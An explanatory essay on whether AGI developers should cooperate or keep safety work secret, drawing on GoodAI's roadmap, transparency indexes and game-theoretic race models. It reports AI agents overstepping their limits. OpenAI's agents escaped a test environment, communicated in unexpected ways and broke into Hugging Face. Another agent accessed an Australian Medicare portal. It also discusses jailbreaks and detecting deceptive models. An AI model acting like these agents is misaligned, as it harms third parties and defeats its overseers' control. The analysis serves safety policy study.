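# Collaboration or secrecy among AGI developers: what trust requires and how to tell a working alliance from publicity

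## The two strategies and where developers stand between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and each has to decide how much to tell the others. A company with a collaborative strategy shares its safety work, and possibly its development work, with rival projects. A company with a stealth strategy keeps its research and progress private and does any safety work in-house. The choice matters most among frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models of their time.

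Safety work is whatever a developer does to keep its models from causing serious harm. One risk is misuse, such as a customer using a model to run a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers respond with safeguards, which they test. The other risk is loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists defenses against this: careful training, methods for looking inside a model to see what it is doing, and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

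All of this takes time. A developer that spends three extra months on tests may lose customers to one that skips them, so every company in the industry could hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower, more careful race. One proposed solution is for rivals to cooperate, but a competitor can also use whatever a company shows it as reassurance.

### GoodAI's fork in the road

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) presents both strategies. GoodAI is a small research company in Prague. The video-game developer Marek Rosa founded it in 2014 with $10 million of his own money, and it had about twenty researchers by the end of 2017 (Rosa, 2017, *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*).

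The roadmap is a diagram with commentary that follows an imaginary company, C1, through three possible futures. In one, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing to finish theirs, becomes anxious, deploys the system before anyone has assured its safety, and loses control of it. In a gentler future, narrow AI (systems for particular tasks) gradually develops into AGI, and a consortium on the safety of narrow systems gives companies a chance to learn to trust each other.

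In the future scenario that GoodAI headed "AI race: focus on safety", developers face a choice between collaboration and stealth. They start out seeing AGI mainly as a source of economic and social power. At this stage they do a lot of safety work but keep most research private, and their alliances are no more than what GoodAI called "superficial PR coalitions". A coalition is superficial if its members would have behaved the same without it.

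Under the collaborative strategy, a few companies first work together ad hoc on low-stakes safety problems, largely to build trust. The group may then grow into an international body that develops AGI jointly. GoodAI called its hypothetical version "United AI", after the United Nations, and had its members collaborate on algorithms as well as safety. It listed the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and non-profits founded in 2016, among the initiatives already preparing the way for such collaboration. GoodAI thought this strategy was more likely than the other to produce a powerful and safe AGI, because all the available talent in the world could then contribute to safety features and testing.

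On the stealth branch developers carry on with safety work internally, because they do not trust each other enough to do it together. GoodAI followed this branch to two places:

- Several AGIs with different owners appear at around the same time, through a leak, because competitors were close anyway, or because the creators gave the technology away. The owners might fight for absolute control. They might also settle into a stable arrangement like the one after the Second World War, with an AGI economy that some people can enter and others cannot.
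- C1 keeps its AGI within its own walls, through team culture and security, and holds a monopoly. It might conquer the world, share the proceeds or keep them. In the oddest ending C1 loses interest in the rest of us and leaves Earth to explore the universe without anyone noticing.

Developers do safety work under both of GoodAI's strategies, but the strategies differ in whether anyone outside a company can know how careful it is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the stealth condition rather well in November 2026 when an interviewer asked him about safety at Anthropic. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

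The case for the collaborative branch is thin, though. Pooling talent helps only if members send good people and share their best methods, and GoodAI proposed nothing that would make them do so. It conceded that finding the right incentives to cooperate "remains one of the biggest challenges". It also did not mention that a United AI that took in every serious developer would itself be a monopoly, only with more owners, and that the worry about C1's motives would apply to whoever ran it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) defends competition partly as a check on the concentration of power.

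### Where the advice to start small came from

GoodAI had been working on the idea for over a year when six people, four of them from GoodAI, met at its Prague office on 29 May 2017. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), which reported on the meeting, proposed that rivals begin with joint work in which a partner would lose little commercially if the other side cheated. Its examples were developing talent together and bringing safety researchers into contact with industry. It also proposed that alliances welcome new members but let them in gradually, starting them on matters of little competitive importance, so that trust could build before anyone had much to lose.

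They also wanted a kind of safety helpline that any developer could use without disclosing its identity or its work. They cautioned, citing a formal race model, that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe.

That October, fourteen people met in Tokyo for a follow-up. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the discussion, recorded some doubts about the whole enterprise. Competition focuses effort and promotes the best solutions, so perhaps it is better to guide the race than to try to avoid it. Actors who compromise too much may also end up with something too diluted to matter. They held that cooperation between actors needs trust, which depends on predictability, so actors who are open about their values and goals and act consistently are more likely to form lasting alliances.

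The Tokyo report also used a more demanding definition of AGI: a system that performs a broad set of intellectual tasks "while continually improving itself". If self-improvement compounds, one developer could pull years ahead of everyone (the report's "winner takes all" path) and would then have little reason to honour earlier agreements. If it does not, many developers advance at a similar level, which the report called co-evolution, and each will continue to need the others' goodwill. Released models in 2026 look more like co-evolution. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight rivals, whose trained models anyone can download and run. That estimate does not show how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are.

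Other groups soon gave the same advice. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes, to create precedent and infrastructure for later. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues repeated the recommendation in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report on the institute's 2019 meeting, and applied it to Chinese developers, with partnerships between individual laboratories, consortia and expert communities as possible channels. These sources are not fully independent, since Afanasjeva co-wrote both the Prague report and the 2018 white paper, her employer published the roadmap, and the 2019 report quotes the 2018 one.

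The advice comes from an overlapping group of people and is based on scenarios. Nobody at the Prague and Tokyo workshops collected data on how companies behave or tested whether small exchanges between rivals lead to larger ones. GoodAI acknowledged this, describing its roadmap as offering "a few vivid examples". The roadmap is useful as a vocabulary and as a list of places where a plan could go wrong, but it is not evidence that starting small works.

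### Degrees of cooperation

Several kinds of cooperation lie between complete secrecy and a United AI, and a company can accept one while refusing the next. They appear here roughly in order of how much a partner could lose if the other side cheated, starting with the least.

1. Publishing: a company releases safety results for anyone to use and asks for nothing back. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top", rests partly on this, since other companies can adopt a safety technique once someone has published it.
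2. Sharing threat reports: developers tell each other about attacks, misuse and weaknesses they have found, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to do. The practice is familiar from cybersecurity, where companies exchange the technical signatures of an attack and the defences against it.
3. Testing each other's models, or cross-evaluation: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published what they found.
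4. Common standards: six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 have committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
5. An agreed pace: under a pacing agreement, developers slow the growth of AI capability until safety work catches up. Amodei called in September 2026 for industry and democratic governments to govern the pace together, which remains a proposal.
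6. Joint development: rivals build models or core technology together, with shared staff, computing power or results. United AI is the example, and it is imaginary.

The order is only rough. Developers give up almost nothing by signing a vague standard, but they could give up a great deal by agreeing to a test that requires access to an unreleased model. The law also treats these activities differently. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the US competition authorities' 2014 policy on sharing technical threat information does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

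UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Each company decided alone, without a promise from the other to do the same, though their restraint is easy to mistake for an agreed pace.

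### Open about some things, closed about others

A company can combine the two strategies by sharing the results of a safety test while hiding how it trained the model. A rival can then learn that the test catches deceptive behaviour, and adopt it, without learning anything about the data or methods behind the model that failed. Anthropic uses both strategies. While Amodei was publishing an account of its safety measures, the company was moving the training of sensitive models onto isolated computing clusters to make their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

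A company can also open itself to outsiders who are not competitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal material. Depending on the evaluation, this could include source code, training data and saved versions of its models. Rivals will see only what is in the public reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the laboratories have given outsiders less than the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

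Safety information can also be commercially sensitive. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Outsiders could use the published figure to check whether OpenAI was keeping to a threshold, but competitors could also use it to see how fast OpenAI was improving. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is commercially sensitive. This problem is much smaller when developers publish a safety technique than when they agree on a pace of development.

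### The main developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are trying to catch up. A great deal of money is at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, while OpenAI, citing safety, ruled out a listing in 2026. The three leaders now at least talk to each other about safety. OpenAI disclosed in September that it was working on safety measures with the other two, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg story, adds that the contacts had run for several weeks and that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately commented. On 30 November the leaders of all three companies called for limits or government oversight within hours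 of each other. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute the difficulty to competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. Some observers distrust the appeals themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, sees "regulatory capture" in rules that giants can afford but start-ups cannot. The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, binds nobody in China, where many of the open-weight competitors are based.

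## Deciding what to keep private, and what secrecy costs

Before a developer approaches a rival about safety, it has to decide what it is willing to show. Every AI company has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a model's weights. But hiding those easily becomes a habit of hiding everything related to them, including test results that would help the whole industry.

### Six reasons for secrecy

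The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect a commercial lead. Discovering a training method takes many failed experiments, and a rival who reads a description of it can skip them. Other things also protect a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that copying an idea takes time even when nobody hides it, and that its inventor may have something else that the idea makes more valuable. For a frontier developer, this could be its data centres or its customers. Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because good researchers like to publish and build a reputation. Most safety research would do little to help a rival build a stronger model, so there is rarely a commercial reason to keep it private. The exceptions are safety methods that reveal how a model was trained and those that customers pay for. A bank will pay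 more for a model that does not leak its data, so a company that knows how to build one may want to keep the method from its competitors.

Another worry is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. A rival with ordinary customer access can do this by asking a large number of questions and training on the answers. Keeping papers secret doesn't prevent distillation, so companies restrict what their models show. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model works through a problem, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding that text also deprives outsiders of some of the best evidence they could have about why a model misbehaved. But a safety researcher can learn a good deal from far fewer examples than distillation needs, so a company could show a selection to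 a rival's safety team under contract and lose very little.

Theft is another reason for secrecy, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying and strip out its safeguards. This risk justifies hiding the weights and the details of how the company guards them, but not hiding what the model did in a test. If an incident report describes a hole in the company's security, the company can fix the hole before publishing the report or leave that part out.

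Of the reasons for secrecy, misuse bears most directly on safety research, because much of that research looks for ways safeguards fail. Criminals can use a published method for getting around a safeguard, but the people who most need the finding are other developers whose models have the same weakness. The danger is therefore a reason to delay publication and choose the first readers carefully, rather than to tell nobody.

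Lawyers worry that a candid report of a near-accident will be used as evidence in court. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI that November, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Frank internal memos about those incidents would have helped the state build its case. Fear of lawsuits explains a lot of silence, but silence doesn't help the people whom the next accident harms, and concealment can look worse in court than the incident itself.

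Investors want profits that competitors cannot easily copy, and bad news about safety can lower the value of their shares. A company about to raise money therefore has a reason to withhold such news until afterwards. But investors bear the loss if a hidden problem surfaces later, and a listed company, as Anthropic now is, has to tell its shareholders about material risks. Investors' interests can justify keeping business plans private, but not safety findings.

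Bostrom similarly called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not lead to too much openness about everything else.

### How the field closed

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name. The clearest sign of change was OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Because the report gave the two reasons together, readers could not tell how much each had mattered.

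Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper also reported that the laboratory had stopped a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the staff were right, Google DeepMind used rules it had adopted for commercial reasons to block a safety finding that its competitor OpenAI needed most.

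### What developers disclose now

The best measure of how much developers now disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run.) The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), dates from December 2025. It scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic.

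The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. OpenAI's score had fallen 14 points in a year, and Meta's had fallen 29. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in an excellent one.

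The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers had also changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and several became stricter. In earlier editions a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the same warning about comparing the two years. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

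The total is also an imprecise measure of openness about safety, because only about a quarter of the indicators deal with risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability. A company can lose points for not disclosing its water use or its organisation chart. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Few developers of any kind share their training code, according to Stanford's latest AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

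Stanford HAI concluded that disclosure depends more on how much each company prioritises it than on incentives across the industry. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests a company can disclose more without waiting for the others. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete at the frontier, so its transparency score of 95 is weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Anthropic could disclose without losing ground to competitors.

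The index also covers only released models, and in 2026 some of the most important models were unreleased. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", about as large as its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. ITPro reported that OpenAI later decided against releasing the next model in its Astra line because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. A company can use a model like this in its own research for as long as it likes, and outsiders will know only what the company tells them.

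### The best case for working in private

The reasons so far mostly serve the company. Bostrom made a better argument for secrecy, which concerns everybody's safety.

If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. If making a finished system safe then takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but one with a month's lead would have to give up its place to a less careful competitor. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is less careful. The same problem arises when safety reduces performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

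Leads in 2026 are short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are four months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task each can complete. In four months, the task length that closed models can handle grows by a factor of 1.74. Mozilla campaigns for open models and might want the gap to look small, but the research organisation Epoch AI also puts it at four months. Bostrom's six months of safety work would use up the whole lead. The gap between one closed developer and the next may be even smaller.

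This is a serious argument for hiding algorithms and source code, but not for hiding a test for deception, which makes nobody's model stronger. Bostrom also thought secrecy could make a project less safe. People can fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders can correct the mistake, but only if they can see enough of the project.

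He also considered a compromise in which a company publishes freely while AGI is far off and becomes secretive as it gets near. But a company that can reverse its openness has made no credible promise to share the benefits later. OpenAI's history illustrates this problem fairly well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studied how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had no products to protect, so its reasons for secrecy deserve more attention than a company's.

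Its main worry was that nobody can tell in advance where a deep insight will lead. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, offered two comparisons from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its discoverer could publish it without worry. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If a theory of safe AI turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might speed up unsafe AI too.

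MIRI also thought that secrecy helped people think. Its researchers had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous to share. They reported that in closed sessions they could have the idea first and worry about publication later. Much of the early work was too muddled to be worth explaining to others anyway. But MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback and struggle to show donors what they were paying for. It would also lose some chances to work with the few outsiders studying the same problems.

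In late 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort. By January 2024 the organisation had turned to policy and public communication, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the research's failure, since the project was unlikely to succeed from the start. But outsiders could learn little from the failed approaches because they never saw them.

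MIRI's secrecy is a limited precedent for a company, because MIRI was hiding basic theory, while a frontier developer's findings are mostly about models that people already use. Soares also conceded that the risk of helping capabilities matters less if AGI is near, because a new theory would not have time to change how others build AGI. A developer that expects AGI within a few years therefore has a weaker case for hiding theory than MIRI thought it had in 2018.

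Safe Superintelligence Inc. tried to turn the stealth strategy into a business. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. This plan reduces commercial pressure, since a company without products has no launch dates to meet and no customers to lose while it runs more tests. Investors were willing to wait, and by April 2025 they valued the company at $32 billion.

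The plan to get safety right in private has since loosened. Gross left in mid-2025. That November Sutskever, the company's founder, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might release something earlier, and conceded that he now put more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He said aircraft and computer operating systems became safer largely because people used them and fixed what went wrong.

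### Private safety work in practice

A company that does its safety work alone has to notice its own problems and act on them. The Hugging Face incident is a good test of this because much of the timeline is now public. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards reduced, when its agents got out of the test environment and into other companies' systems. The agents do not seem to have been trying to cause harm, and Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

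OpenAI's technical report is the source for the events at OpenAI in May and early July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the date each company went public.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate with one another through shared internal software in unexpected ways | Nothing public |
| Early July | Agents compromise the same software and cause an outage | Nothing public |
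| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet come forward | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose it is |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The attacker's identity |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The warning signs in May and early July |

OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It moved quickly once it knew what had happened. By its own account, it identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a day before it said so in public. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was involved.

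If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents had found an unplanned way to communicate, companies running similar tests could have looked for the same behaviour in their own systems. They had good reason to look, because developers share suppliers as well as methods, and a near-accident at one company is a warning to others that use the same contractor. ITPro has since traced "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular.

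An early report might not have saved Hugging Face, however, because the agents got out in July through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. A company also can't report a warning sign it has overlooked. Sharing might have helped OpenAI itself more. An engineer who has to explain an odd event to a rival's safety team must first work out what it means, and the rival's team has no particular wish to believe it was harmless. Bostrom had this kind of correction for self-deception in mind.

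The other incident involved a longer delay. In June 2026 an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report about it in September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. If the developer knew in June, the people running the portal had no reason for about three months to look for the weakness or check what the agent had seen. If the developer discovered the access only later, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system.

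The two incidents show that capable, well-funded safety teams can miss things that matter to people outside the company, who then find out late. Two incidents are too few to show that secretive developers have more accidents than open ones, and a company that published everything could still have ignored an outage in July.

### Four release decisions

A company can choose who sees a result, when they see it and how much detail they get. MIRI wanted to be able to decide separately for each finding whether to share it with the general public, with other closed safety groups or only with groups that have good security.

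In a hypothetical case, a developer's researchers bring it four results in the same week. For each result, the developer should ask what other developers could do with it, how much closer it would bring a rival to a stronger model, and what a criminal could do with it.

The jailbreak report is the easiest to decide on. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model answers a question it should refuse. This one gets the company's model to explain how to break into computer networks, and it probably works on competitors' models too. Those competitors could fix the flaw within days, and they would learn nothing about how to build a better model. Criminals would gain the most from immediate publication. The company should therefore send the working prompts to the affected developers the same day, through an information-sharing agreement if it belongs to one, and publish a general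 description after 60 days. It should keep to that date even if one developer has not fixed the problem, because otherwise the slowest developer could delay the disclosure to every company's customers.

An evaluation method should go to more people. Suppose it tests whether a model behaves worse when the situation suggests that nobody is watching. Other developers could run the test on their own models, and customers could compare the results. A rival would learn what the company worries about, but very little about how it trains. The main danger is that the questions leak into training data, and a model may then pass only because it was trained on the answers. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed this kind of overlap. So the company should publish the method, the scoring code and a few sample questions, and give the remaining questions to an independent tester. It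 should also publish its own model's score, even if it is bad. If the test were about building biological weapons, the questions themselves would be dangerous, and the sample questions should stay private too.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a harder case. Suppose a company's researchers find a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear when the model is about to mislead a user. It catches 70% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, the detector raises about 70 false alarms for every deception it catches. If the company shared the finding, other researchers could improve the detector and test whether it works on other models.

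But this is also the sort of result that worried MIRI, since a better understanding of how a model works might help somebody build a more capable one. Nobody can rule that out, but the company can give two researchers who weren't involved in the discovery 30 days to find a specific way to use it to make a model stronger or cheaper. If they find none, the company should publish the detector and its error rates, and leave out the details of the model's architecture. This reverses MIRI's default, because whoever wants secrecy now has to justify it. The new default is better when leads last about four months, since rivals may well make the same discovery before a long embargo ends.

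The training method is the hardest of the four to decide on. It halves the rate at which agents exceed their instructions, but it also cuts the cost of training by a fifth, and a rival would adopt it for the saving alone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which behaviour is better, had similarly mixed effects. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early form of it in 2017, partly as safety work. It made models better behaved across the industry, but it also later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, and probably sped up the race between developers.

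The company should first try to separate the method's safety benefit from its saving in training costs. If it can make a version that keeps most of the benefit without the saving, it can publish that version. If not, it should keep the recipe private but publish the change in the agents' behaviour. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company, should confirm that change. Rivals would at least know that the improvement is possible. The company could later offer the recipe to a partner that had earned its trust. It should also set a date, perhaps six months away, to reconsider. If by then agents elsewhere are breaking into hospitals or banks, and the method would probably have stopped them, the company should share the recipe even if that saves a rival a fifth of its training costs.

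## Estimating whether a rival will cooperate

Once a company has decided what it can show a rival, it has to judge whether the rival will do its part. That judgement is mostly about the rival's incentives, which are easier to study than its character. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, turned the problem into a calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else. A company defects if it lets that investment drop to move faster.

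They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: the company loses little if it cooperates and the rival doesn't.
- Low advantage: the company gains little by cheating a rival that cooperates.
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither cooperates.

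All five fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates. Let *a* be what the company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cheats a cooperative rival, and *d* if neither cooperates. The company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The left side is what it can expect from cooperating and the right side what it can expect from defecting. Trust is *p*, and the other four factors are the four payoffs. (A footnote in the paper that restates the factors appears to swap *b* and *c*.)

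### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose two developers are considering a promise to run three months of safety tests before every major release. One of them estimates that if both kept the promise, it would gain $100 million from fewer accidents and more confident customers. If it ran the tests and the rival skipped them, it would lose $60 million in sales. If it skipped them and the rival didn't, it would gain $80 million. If neither ran them, it would gain nothing.

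The company thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will keep its word. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = $36 million, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 80 = $48 million. So the company should defect, even though it thinks the rival will probably cooperate and both would do best if both cooperated. Cooperating becomes the better choice only if the company is more than 75% confident that the rival will keep its word.

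| Change | Value of cooperating ($m) | Value of defecting ($m) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 48 | 75% |
| Trust rises from 60% to 80% | 68 | 64 | 75% |
| Gain from mutual cooperation rises from 100 to 130 | 54 | 48 | 55% |
| Loss from cooperating alone falls from 60 to 20 | 52 | 48 | 50% |
| Gain from cheating falls from 80 to 50 | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| Mutual defection costs 40 instead of nothing | 36 | 32 | 50% |

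Any one of these changes is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Exposure is often the easiest to change, because a company can reduce it by choosing a smaller project without waiting for the rival to become more trustworthy.

Trust matters in this example only because cheating a cooperative rival pays less than cooperating with it. If cheating paid $120 million, the company would do better to cheat even if it were sure the rival would cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma. To solve it, the companies would have to make cheating less profitable, for instance with a penalty; more meetings between their safety teams would not be enough. It is therefore worth comparing *a* with *c* before estimating *p*.

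Repeated interaction also encourages cooperation. Suppose the rival would never cooperate again after being cheated. Cheating pays $120 million once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation pays $100 million each round. Cooperation is the better choice if each round has at least a one-in-six chance of leading to another. Askell and colleagues warned, though, that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has no future cooperation to lose by cheating.

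If a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it more in return. The same is true of distrust, so some forgiveness is useful. Without it, a single misunderstanding could end the cooperation.

A rival can also break a promise without meaning to, for instance by overlooking a warning sign it had agreed to report. A company should therefore estimate a rival's willingness and competence separately. If there is a 90% chance that the rival means to keep its promise and a 70% chance that it can, *p* is 63%.

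### A race between two teams

The inequality requires payoffs as inputs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that derives a developer's behaviour from its position in a race.

Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

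In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the losing team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

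Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the stronger one the leader and the weaker one the follower. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to choose a safety level below *s* minus the capability gap. It would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − gap, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity). So the follower will cut its safety and overtake if

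*s* − gap > *s* × (1 − enmity)

which simplifies to *s* > gap ÷ enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of gap ÷ enmity, or 1 if the result is higher than 1. This is the formula in the paper.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%, the same effect as doubling the gap. At the lower enmity, the follower could still overtake by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3. It can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

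### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
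|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose precautions suited to an average race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, even if both teams are very capable.

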